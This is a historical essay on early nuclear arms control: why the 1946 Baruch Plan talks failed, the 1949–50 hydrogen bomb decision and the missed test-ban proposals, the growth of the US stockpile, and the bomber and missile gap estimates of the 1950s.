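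The Soviet position on inspection softened in the six months after Baruch's speech, although Gosling's statement that neither side "budged an inch" is true of the central dispute. In the autumn Molotov proposed general disarmament to the General Assembly, and on 14 December the Assembly adopted a resolution on reducing armaments with Soviet support. It called for an international system of control and inspection, and for treaties that would both prohibit atomic weapons and control atomic energy. The resolution did not settle whether the ban or the controls would come first, so each government could vote for it without giving up its position.

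On 30 December the commission approved its first report to the Security Council by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report adopted the essentials of the American plan, including the end of the veto over punishment. That morning Gromyko had again called for an early treaty banning atomic weapons, according to a news report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

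Accounts differ on where and when this vote took place. Zaidi and Dafoe put it in the Security Council, but the tally rules that out, because the Council had only 11 members, while the commission had those 11 plus Canada. Gosling gives the date as 31 December, which is when the commission's chairman sent the report to the Council, according to a UN Security Council record.

The Soviet Union had no veto in the commission, so its abstention did not stop the report. But the abstention showed that the plan would fail in the Council, where Moscow had a veto and could argue that the proposal to remove it violated the Charter. By the time the Council began discussing the report early in 1947, the American plan was effectively dead. The commission kept meeting, and in 1948, according to an official United Nations record, the Soviet delegation complained that the commission had had almost two years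 to draft a treaty prohibiting atomic weapons. The delegation still described such a treaty as the most urgent task.

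## Why the talks failed, and whether another offer could have succeeded

The talks may have failed because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and no offer would have changed his mind. Another explanation is that Washington designed its offer to protect its monopoly. Both governments may also have faced obstacles that no wording could have removed. These explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether a better American offer would have made any difference.

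### Stalin's commitment to his own bomb

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that cables between Stalin and Molotov in the autumn of 1946 show they followed the talks closely. He warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a coherent alternative.

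The most revealing exchange is about inspection. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, urged Molotov and Beria to abandon their "passive defense", because the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control. He suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved this two days later.

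Molotov presented this apparent concession as an answer to American criticism, and the Soviet Union would have had a veto in the Security Council. Two years later, the Soviet position on the order of steps was the same. According to a November 1948 draft directive to Soviet delegates, summarised in the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

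Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, historians whose work Zaidi and Dafoe draw on, find that Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or offset the American bomb with larger conventional forces. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. If he was right, Washington was also partly responsible. The Soviet crash programme does not settle whether Stalin would have accepted another offer either, since the United States also kept making bombs during the talks.

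The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, writes that Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. The point about sovereignty is sound, but "close" is an exaggeration, because the first Soviet reactor started up only in December 1946 and the first bomb test came more than two and a half years later.

Stalin would very probably have refused any plan that stopped his programme while the Americans kept their bombs. It is less clear how he would have answered an offer of early American disarmament, because nobody made one.

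### Wallace's "two cards"

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the best-known American criticism of the Baruch Plan in a letter to Truman of 23 July 1946. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to negotiate with: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had advanced, or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile, working plants, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would show both cards immediately, and the United States would then decide whether "to continue to play the game". Wallace wanted a treaty that fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

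In a note of 17 September (Truman Library, 1946), Truman recalled that he had asked for Wallace's letter and had described it to his staff as "a great political document". The Commerce Department published the letter the next day because it seemed likely to leak, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. In it, Wallace accepted that the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up, but he still thought the United States should seek an agreement. On 19 September, after a long conversation with Wallace, Truman wrote in another note held by the Truman Library that he was afraid Wallace was "fuzzy" in his thinking. Truman removed Wallace from the Cabinet soon afterwards.

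Wallace's criticism does not prove that the Americans wanted Moscow to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe mention a view that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, and they conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. But the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had already given the United States much the same protection, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants believed their plan could work. It seems more likely that American officials would have accepted an agreement, but only on terms that kept their country safe if the agreement collapsed, and those terms left the Soviet Union exposed.

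### The problem of stages

The parties could not do everything at once, so one side had to act first and risk the other stopping. The United States could take the information and abandon the agreement if the Soviet Union disclosed its mines and plants first, while the Soviet Union could finish its bomb in secret if the United States disarmed first. OSTI notes that Gromyko wanted measures to ensure compliance only after the ban was in force. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked in its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

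Suppose Moscow values a completed agreement at 10, and disclosing its secrets and then seeing the Americans withdraw at a loss of 30. It should begin only if it thinks Washington is more than 75% likely to complete the process. An American government that disarms first needs the same confidence in Moscow if its figures are the same, and in 1946 neither government was close to that confident in the other.

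Negotiators can ease this problem by dividing the process into small steps. If a side would lose only 5 from a broken promise, the confidence it needs falls to one in three. But atomic secrets were hard to divide. The United States could resume making bombs after a halt, but the Soviet Union could not make the location of a uranium mine secret again after revealing it. The Americans had the same worry about the bomb's design, so they wanted to disclose it last.

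A more generous sequence would also have met resistance in Washington. When Byrnes took the American proposal to Moscow in December 1945, he left out key passages on stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control can fail because inspectors may learn things that would help their own government win a war. An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is not enough, they argue, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

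In their model, one state monitors another that could arm in secret. The second state weighs the profit from cheating against the reward it receives for complying, which it loses if the first state catches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, it complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the work if no weapon results. R is the reward for complying, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of a year's work.

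Suppose the Soviet programme has a one-in-five chance of success each year, a bomb would be worth 30 to Moscow, and a year's work costs 1. The expected net gain from a year's work is then 5. Suppose an agreement would also save the two countries a total of 10 by preventing an arms race. If the Americans rely on spies who detect cheating one time in ten, Moscow would need a reward of about 18 to comply, which is more than the agreement saves. If inspectors always detect cheating, a reward of 5 is enough, and the United States keeps the other 5 saved. But if the inspectors' information would raise the value of an attack by more than 5, the United States would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. With weaker inspection, Moscow would need a larger reward and the United States would gain less from complying, so it would help only if it also revealed much less of military use.

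In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both sides can arm, as they could in 1946.

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about what inspectors would see. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country, and geologists looking for uranium in every likely region would have supplied some of the missing information. Some Americans were openly calling for preventive war. The United States also had something to hide, since a full inspection would have revealed that it had only nine bombs in the summer of 1946.

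This explanation is hard to separate from Stalin's determination to have a bomb, because a government that intends to build one will also refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's other cases at least show that a refusal can have a different motive. After the 1991 Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of large warships, which governments could monitor by spying.

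The Americans had no similar way of checking on Soviet atomic plants, and better technology might not have solved the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that improved monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if it also improves espionage.

### Why Washington offered so little

American officials had less reason to compromise because many of them expected a long monopoly. From November 1945, Groves usually said it would last twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's confidence in early 1946 directly to him. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a less favourable one because they expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

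Secrecy protected Groves's estimate from criticism. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing their case freely. Some of the relevant evidence was not secret. Zaidi and Dafoe report a calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project, so a government willing to impose hardship on its people could clearly afford a bomb.

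A better forecast might not have produced a better offer. In surveys from September 1945, about 90% of Americans thought their country could not keep the secret for long, and about 70% opposed sharing it, so at least about 60% must have held both opinions. Officials who learned that the lead was short might have concentrated on making more bombs.

Congress was also becoming less willing to share atomic information. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), Truman had linked the domestic control of atomic energy to "achieving a durable peace". On 16 February, two weeks after he released the letter, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Members of Congress then toughened McMahon's bill, renaming its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and making everything about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons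 secret by default, however someone had obtained it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 1 June and the House by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act a week after the Soviet refusal, so the Act cannot have caused it. But the Act cut off atomic information to Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb and had wartime agreements with Washington about sharing the results. A Congress that would not share this information with allies was unlikely to approve giving it to an international body that included the Soviet Union. The fight over the bill also distracted the scientists who most wanted international control. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, they spent far more effort in 1946 on keeping the domestic programme under civilian control than on analysing the American plans for an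 agreement.

Truman chose Baruch in March largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report and picked advisers who knew little about atomic energy. Gosling notes that the consultants had deliberately said nothing about the veto, but Baruch made it a central issue. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the veto hardly mattered, but Baruch had publicly insisted on removing it so often that he had little room to compromise.

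Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch. A more flexible negotiator might have made an agreement more acceptable to Moscow, but a treaty would still have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Baruch's conditions may have made that approval easier to get.

### Other offers and another Soviet leader

Bohr wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin before using the bomb. The timing had advantages, since the United States had no bombs to give up and Stalin had not yet begun his crash programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the Manhattan Project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away little. Stimson made a similar case in September 1945 in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, predicting that a direct approach would inspire trust and might even speed up political change in the Soviet Union.

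Little in the Soviet record supports that hope. An earlier approach might have removed one grievance, but the two governments would still have had to agree on stages and inspection, which Bohr had not worked out. Roosevelt also seems unlikely to have done better than Truman if he had lived. Craig and Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

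The United States would have given up few bombs by halting production during the talks. The stockpile grew from nine bombs in 1946 to 13 in 1947, so a year's halt would have meant about four fewer bombs, or a somewhat larger loss if the plants had also stopped producing fissile material. The halt would have answered *Pravda*'s complaint, and if Stalin had still refused to negotiate seriously, Washington would have had better evidence of his intentions. But the Soviet Union could not have confirmed the halt without visiting American plants, and its own programme would presumably have continued. The offer was probably worth making, though it was unlikely to lead to a treaty.

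A different Soviet leader might have mattered more, because Stalin controlled atomic diplomacy personally and left his diplomats little freedom. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The records of the most obvious successors give limited support for this. Beria was running the bomb programme, and in October 1946 Molotov warned the United Nations that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

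### Whether failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined": it had so many causes that removing one or two would not have saved the talks. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have been enough. They think an agreement would have required radically different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union that accepted junior status, leaders far more worried about an arms race, or rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. If equality would have helped, the American monopoly was one of the obstacles to agreement.

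The best reason to doubt their conclusion is that the causes were connected, as they acknowledge. Stalin's ambitions, the problem of inspection and American reluctance might each have had, say, an 80% chance of preventing an agreement. If they were independent, the chance of success was 0.8%, and removing one obstacle would have raised it only to 4%. But if all three came from the same mistrust, the chance could have been as high as 20%, and reducing that mistrust would have weakened all three. The evidence about Stalin is also incomplete, because he never had to answer an offer of early American disarmament.

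Zaidi and Dafoe are also judging the prospects of full international control. A smaller agreement would have required less of both governments, but the interwar limits on warships suggest that it would have had to cover something each side could check from outside the other's territory. In 1946, almost nothing met that condition. A ban on test explosions would later have been a candidate, but the American system for detecting them was not running routinely until the spring of 1949, months before the first Soviet test.

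## After the Soviet test: the hydrogen bomb and the build-up

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs. In the autumn of 1949, officials in Washington argued over whether to seek another lead by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". They did not know whether it would work or how much progress the Soviet Union had made on its own.

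An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, mainly deuterium, a form of hydrogen. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) puts the cost of deuterium at cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for fissile material. Anyone who could ignite deuterium could therefore build a bomb as large as an aircraft or ship could carry. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942, but deuterium alone seemed too hard to ignite, and tritium, another form of hydrogen that would make ignition easier, was very difficult to produce.

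### The advisory committee's recommendation

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Eight of the nine members met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none supported it. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked. The committee was unsure whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs would.

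Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country could set an example of limiting war by holding back. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its stock of atomic bombs.

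The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the United States could very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

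The committee wanted further work on atomic weapons, including studies of new plants to make more fissile material, more work on battlefield weapons, and a programme to develop "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. At his later security hearing, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the Super programme itself and not just a crash effort, but said they had told the Commission that their opposition could not be permanent.

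Several of these scientists had changed their minds before. Galison and Bernstein find that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again from 1947. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed it in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949. Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super at Los Alamos, always wanted to build it.

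### The case for the Super, and Truman's decision

In a letter to Fermi in October 1945, Teller argued that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, its opponents could delay it by some years but not prevent it. He added that international control might be more stable if governments understood the full danger. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, was more concerned with keeping ahead. On 5 October 1949 he urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump", if necessary with as much talent and money as the first atomic bombs had taken. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote, according to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

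The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the United States to be second to none, though they did not ask for a crash programme. They told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that an American decision not to develop it would not stop anyone else from doing so. Senator McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word brief in favour of developing it.

The commissioners were split three to two against the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) told Truman in a memorandum that it could not finally settle the question. Truman appointed a committee of three: Lilienthal, who opposed the Super; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who favoured it; and Acheson, by then Secretary of State. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. According to the essay in The New York Review of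 Books, neither man ever gave solid reasons for hoping that it would.

On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended that Truman go ahead, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they all nodded, he said, "we have no choice." He announced that the Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Acting Secretary of Defense Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman's letter to Lilienthal the same day also ordered work on the means of delivering the hydrogen bomb. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

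Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. But his question to them did not cover how long that would take, whether the atomic stockpile would protect the United States in the meantime, or whether Moscow might agree to a mutual limit. The idea of a mutual limit does not seem to have reached him, partly because of secrecy. George Kennan, who advised Acheson on the policy questions, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, so he could hardly judge whether it could safely wait.

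### Two chances to propose a test ban

The air force's detection of the Soviet explosion had shown that the United States could check a test ban from a distance. The New York Review of Books essay argues that Fermi and Rabi's idea needed only a little more work to become a ban on testing thermonuclear (fusion) weapons. Neither side would have had to admit inspectors. Both could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have been sure without a test that it had a working weapon.

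A ban on any test involving fusion would have covered the boosted bombs that the advisory committee wanted as well as the Super. A limit on the size of explosions would have allowed boosted bombs, but it would have had to be low enough to prevent useful experiments on the Super.

No one developed the proposal in 1949. Fermi and Rabi did not lobby for it, and the officials who prepared papers for the committee of three did not study it. Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much dissent in Washington to be approved in time. The American insistence on international ownership and inspection had become an obstacle to a much smaller agreement that did not require them.

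The idea came up again in 1952. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had worked out a promising design the year before, and the United States had set a test for 1 November. In April, Acheson appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer. Its other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, the president of Dartmouth College and the head of the Carnegie Endowment.

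The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested, only as an illustration, an agreement under which neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. The agreement would show whether the Soviet Union kept its word, without anyone having to inspect Soviet territory. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undercut the American argument that any disarmament had to begin with disclosure and verification.

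The panel then recommended postponing the test. It argued that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible, and that the debris might give them clues to the design. The United States and its allies also had more large cities suitable as targets for such a bomb than the Soviet Union did. The American lead in atomic bombs seemed large enough to make a delay safe. Bush also objected that the test would take place days before a presidential election and commit a new president to a more dangerous world.

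Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always monitor tests from a distance, and hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into accepting disarmament. Acheson and the new Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Truman never saw it.

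Nitze was right to worry about cheating, but the risk was smaller in 1952 than it would have been in 1949. The Soviets would have had to carry out a test to be sure of their weapon, and the United States would probably have detected it. The Americans had a design and a device nearly ready, so they could have answered with their own test fairly soon if they had kept their team together. The United States took about 16 months to get from its first test to its first emergency hydrogen bombs, so a single Soviet test would not have produced an arsenal immediately.

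It is much less clear that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. It would have left the United States with a large lead in atomic bombs and possibly a better design for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb of their own. Still, an offer would have risked little, since Washington could have set a deadline for the reply and tested afterwards.

### How long the second lead lasted

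The United States tested the device, called Mike, at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952. It released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), roughly a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs. Mike had two stages: a small atomic explosion ignited a separate, much larger mass of fusion fuel. This arrangement let designers increase the power almost without limit.

On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, does not count it as a true superbomb. He infers that it used a large amount of fissile material to ignite a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, so it could not be scaled up as a true superbomb could. It yielded a few hundred kilotons, probably less than a twentieth of the yield of the US Mike test. The first Soviet test that York considers comparable came in November 1955 and yielded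 a few megatons.

The length of the American lead depends on which tests one compares:

| Capability | First American test | First Soviet test | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experimental explosion with a significant fusion reaction | May 1951 | August 1953 | Two years and three months |
| Any fusion device, counting from Mike | November 1952 | August 1953 | A little over nine months |
| A two-stage explosion | November 1952 | November 1955 | Three years |
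| A two-stage device with solid fuel, suited to delivery by aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 | Almost 21 months |

Three years is a better measure of the lead in design than nine months, which makes Truman's decision look as though it came just in time. The nine-month figure compares a device that could be made almost arbitrarily powerful with one that could not.

The lead in usable weapons was shorter. Mike weighed about 80 tons and used liquid deuterium, which had to be kept extremely cold, so no aircraft could have dropped it. The Soviet device of 1953 was the first anywhere to use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, and York thinks the Soviets could readily have turned it into a weapon. The first American hydrogen bomb did not enter the stockpile until early 1954, so the United States may have had no lead in usable hydrogen bombs in August 1953. But it did have a bomb of similar power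 to the Soviet device. In November 1952 it had tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used only fission, and according to Norris and colleagues, a high-yield fission bomb entered the stockpile in July 1953.

### NSC 68, Korea and the growth of the stockpile

Lilienthal had asked for a general study of military and diplomatic policy, hoping that it would delay the Super. Acheson included the study in the recommendation of January 1950 but did not delay the decision for it. The study produced NSC 68, which in April called for a large expansion of American military power. Truman did not immediately commit to the cost. He approved NSC 68 as policy in September, three months after North Korea invaded the South. Annual military spending more than tripled, to roughly $50 billion by 1953.

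The Department of Energy's figures show how the nuclear stockpile grew. The averages are calculated from its totals.

| Year | Weapons | Combined yield in megatons | Average yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 62 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 199 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 9,189 | 2,489 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 17,304 | 2,356 |
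| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,099 |

The number of weapons almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, before the United States had any hydrogen bombs in its stockpile. The country would probably have built a large arsenal even if Truman had taken the committee's advice, since the committee favoured more fissile material and more kinds of atomic weapon. Hydrogen bombs accounted for most of the later rise in explosive power. Norris and colleagues estimate that by 1960 about half the total yield was in 2 or 3% of the warheads.

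The Korean War made the build-up much easier to pay for, but it did not start it or fully explain it. The commissioners' advisers were recommending studies of new plants eight months before the invasion. Spending on warheads was highest in fiscal years 1952 to 1964, a period that began a year after the invasion. It totalled $24.3 billion over those 13 years and paid for new uranium enrichment plants, a second plutonium reactor site, in South Carolina, and a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California.

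In 1959 and 1960, the United States built more than 7,000 nuclear weapons a year, more than in any earlier year, even though the fighting in Korea had ended in 1953. Norris and colleagues attribute the continued growth partly to rivalry between the armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear weapons, and to competition between the two weapons laboratories. Once the plants existed, the services found uses for the output, including nuclear artillery shells, land mines and a torpedo.

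### Whether waiting would have cost much

York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the United States could have followed the advisory committee's advice at little risk. He imagined that it had not pursued the Super in 1950 but had kept improving its atomic bombs, including boosted ones, while the Soviet Union went ahead with its own programme.

In what York calls the "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have tested their fusion device in August 1953 and their superbomb in November 1955. The first test would have prompted an American crash programme. At the pace of the actual American effort, which took about 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, the American test would have come in the spring of 1956. York thought it could have come as early as September 1955, because the Americans would have had better computers and the results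 of their boosting experiments. The United States would then have been at most about five months behind the Soviets, and might have been slightly ahead.

York thought it more likely that the Soviet superbomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, after an American one. In reality, the Mike test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed than the one they tested in 1953, and York suggested that they might have learned something about it from the fallout. That suggestion now looks weak, because Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to analyse the debris, but knowing that such an explosion was possible could still have helped them.

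The usual reply is that the Soviet programme was already under way. York agrees that both countries gave the hydrogen bomb high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, and had studied it for years before. This is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. It hardly weakens York's estimate of what the United States would have lost by waiting, because he assumes that the Soviets would have gone ahead anyway.

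A bigger problem for York's argument is that nobody can plan when an invention will happen. Teller and Ulam found their design while physicists were finishing calculations for the May 1951 fusion experiment, which the government had added to its plans because of the Soviet atomic test. Teller said that without a significant test nobody would have had the confidence to continue. Without the 1950 programme, the experiment might not have happened, and the boosting tests might not have led anyone to the same idea by 1955. A delay of two more years would have given the Soviet Union a lead of up to two and a half years in hydrogen bombs.

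Even that lead would have been hard for the Soviet Union to exploit. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons by mid-1953, none of them hydrogen bombs, and the Soviets would have needed years to turn one successful test into a large stock. A Soviet leader would have had to risk hundreds of American atomic attacks to take advantage of a few hydrogen bombs. York's conclusion that waiting would not have been disastrous therefore seems right, despite Strauss's fear that the Soviets would not have given the United States time to catch up. However, York's estimate of a few months' delay is too confident.

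The political risk was greater. The New York Review of Books essay accepts York's technical argument but argues that any president who renounced the weapon would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then built it. York also knew the dates of the Soviet tests when he wrote. In 1949 the advisory committee thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce a superbomb within a decade, but they tested one just over six years later.

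## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. From 1955 they made the opposite mistake and twice forecast a Soviet superiority in long-range weapons that the Soviets never achieved. Each forecast fed a gap scare, a public alarm that a rival is ahead or about to be, which later evidence shows to be false. The United States was still ahead in the second half of the 1950s, but many of its senators, generals and strategists believed it was falling behind, whereas during the monopoly it had known it was ahead.

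### The Moscow air displays

In the early 1950s the Soviet air force had only medium bombers, which could reach North America on one-way missions, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the CIA's history of the estimates. At the May Day parade of 1954 the Soviets showed a single four-engined jet bomber, later known as the Bison, which seemed almost as capable as the American B-52. In April 1955 observers saw as many as ten flying together in rehearsals for the next parade. This was a shock because analysts had not expected series production to start until later that year and had forecast only 50 such bombers in service by mid-1957, according to the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council.

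The bigger alarm came on 13 July 1955, the Soviet Union's Aviation Day, when American air attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine more, then another nine, according to an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. According to the CIA history, these were probably the same ten aircraft flying round more than once. Kaplan notes that some analysts came to suspect this years later but that nobody has confirmed it. Arms Control Wonk (2012) treats the display as a classic case of "deterrence on the cheap".

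### How a sighting became a forecast

Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they flew. To estimate how many more would follow, the analysts studied the Moscow factory that made the bombers. German wartime reconnaissance photographs showed its floor space, and the attachés could watch new aircraft take off for a nearby base. The analysts then applied the "learning curve", an American industry rule for how fast output rises as a workforce gains experience. They also assumed that the factory worked two shifts and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory.

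The resulting forecast of about 500 bombers by the early 1960s went into the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US intelligence agencies. The Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. Separate American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack every target they were thought to want to hit. The match between the two estimates of 500 made the forecast look better supported than it was, because the analysts had chosen their assumptions about the factory with the same Soviet aims in mind.

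The agencies acknowledged some of this. In a March 1956 estimate, they called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and said they had relied partly on how Soviet leaders might judge their own needs. They also warned that the Soviet Union might decide to concentrate on missiles, as it did. The following January, the CIA (1957) repeated the caveat about evidence.

The forecast began to fail when a CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor examined the bombers' tail numbers. The team had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it was allowed to estimate what they cost, and it knew how Soviet factories numbered their goods. The Air Force assumed that Bisons came in batches of ten. In photographs, Proctor's team found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between. Other markings showed that the factory had not had time to build the missing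 aircraft. Each batch therefore contained five aircraft, and output was about half what the NIE projected.

More evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet and began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. At the time, the Air Force claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons. That month's flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, according to the museum page *Metz, France*. The estimates still stayed much too high until the end of 1957, according to the CIA history, so the museum page is too early in treating the pictures as the end of the controversy. The photographs were good evidence about the force of 1956, but they could not show what Soviet factories would build by 1960.

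The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. It relied more on the Bear, a slower propeller-driven bomber, and kept about 100 in service. In 1954, before the air shows, the agencies had projected about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959, which was more accurate than the estimates they made after the shows.

### What the bomber scare cost

The United States responded with more bombers and a huge air-defence network. Norris and colleagues report that by the early 1960s the North American part of the network had 2,612 interceptor aircraft, 274 batteries of Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles, 439 longer-range Bomarc missiles and hundreds of radars, run by 207,000 people. Factories made about 7,000 nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles.

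Norris and colleagues set this against a Soviet force of 100 Bear and 60 Bison heavy bombers. That is about 44 American nuclear warheads made, and about 1,300 people employed, for every Soviet heavy bomber. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Soviet Union also had about 1,100 medium bombers in 1960, and some of their crews might have flown one-way missions. Even without a scare, a country facing a nuclear-armed rival would also have wanted some air defence. But the military began to withdraw the warheads almost as soon as it had them, because by then the expected threat was missiles, which the network could not stop.

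### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. On 4 October the same type of rocket put Sputnik into orbit, which made the announcement credible. President Eisenhower said publicly that the Soviets had merely "put one small ball in the air". According to Arms Control Wonk, his popularity plummeted.

Eisenhower received the Gaither Report on 7 November. It was written by a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped to found RAND. The panel had originally been asked to study civil defence, but it also warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most of the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. It recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. Eisenhower kept the report secret,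 but newspapers soon published its main conclusions.

The panel drew on work at RAND by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that deterrence depended on how much of the American force would survive a surprise attack. His argument was sound, and the bombers were exposed because they sat close together on a few dozen bases. But the urgency depended on how many missiles the Soviets would have and when, and everyone relied on the intelligence estimates for that.

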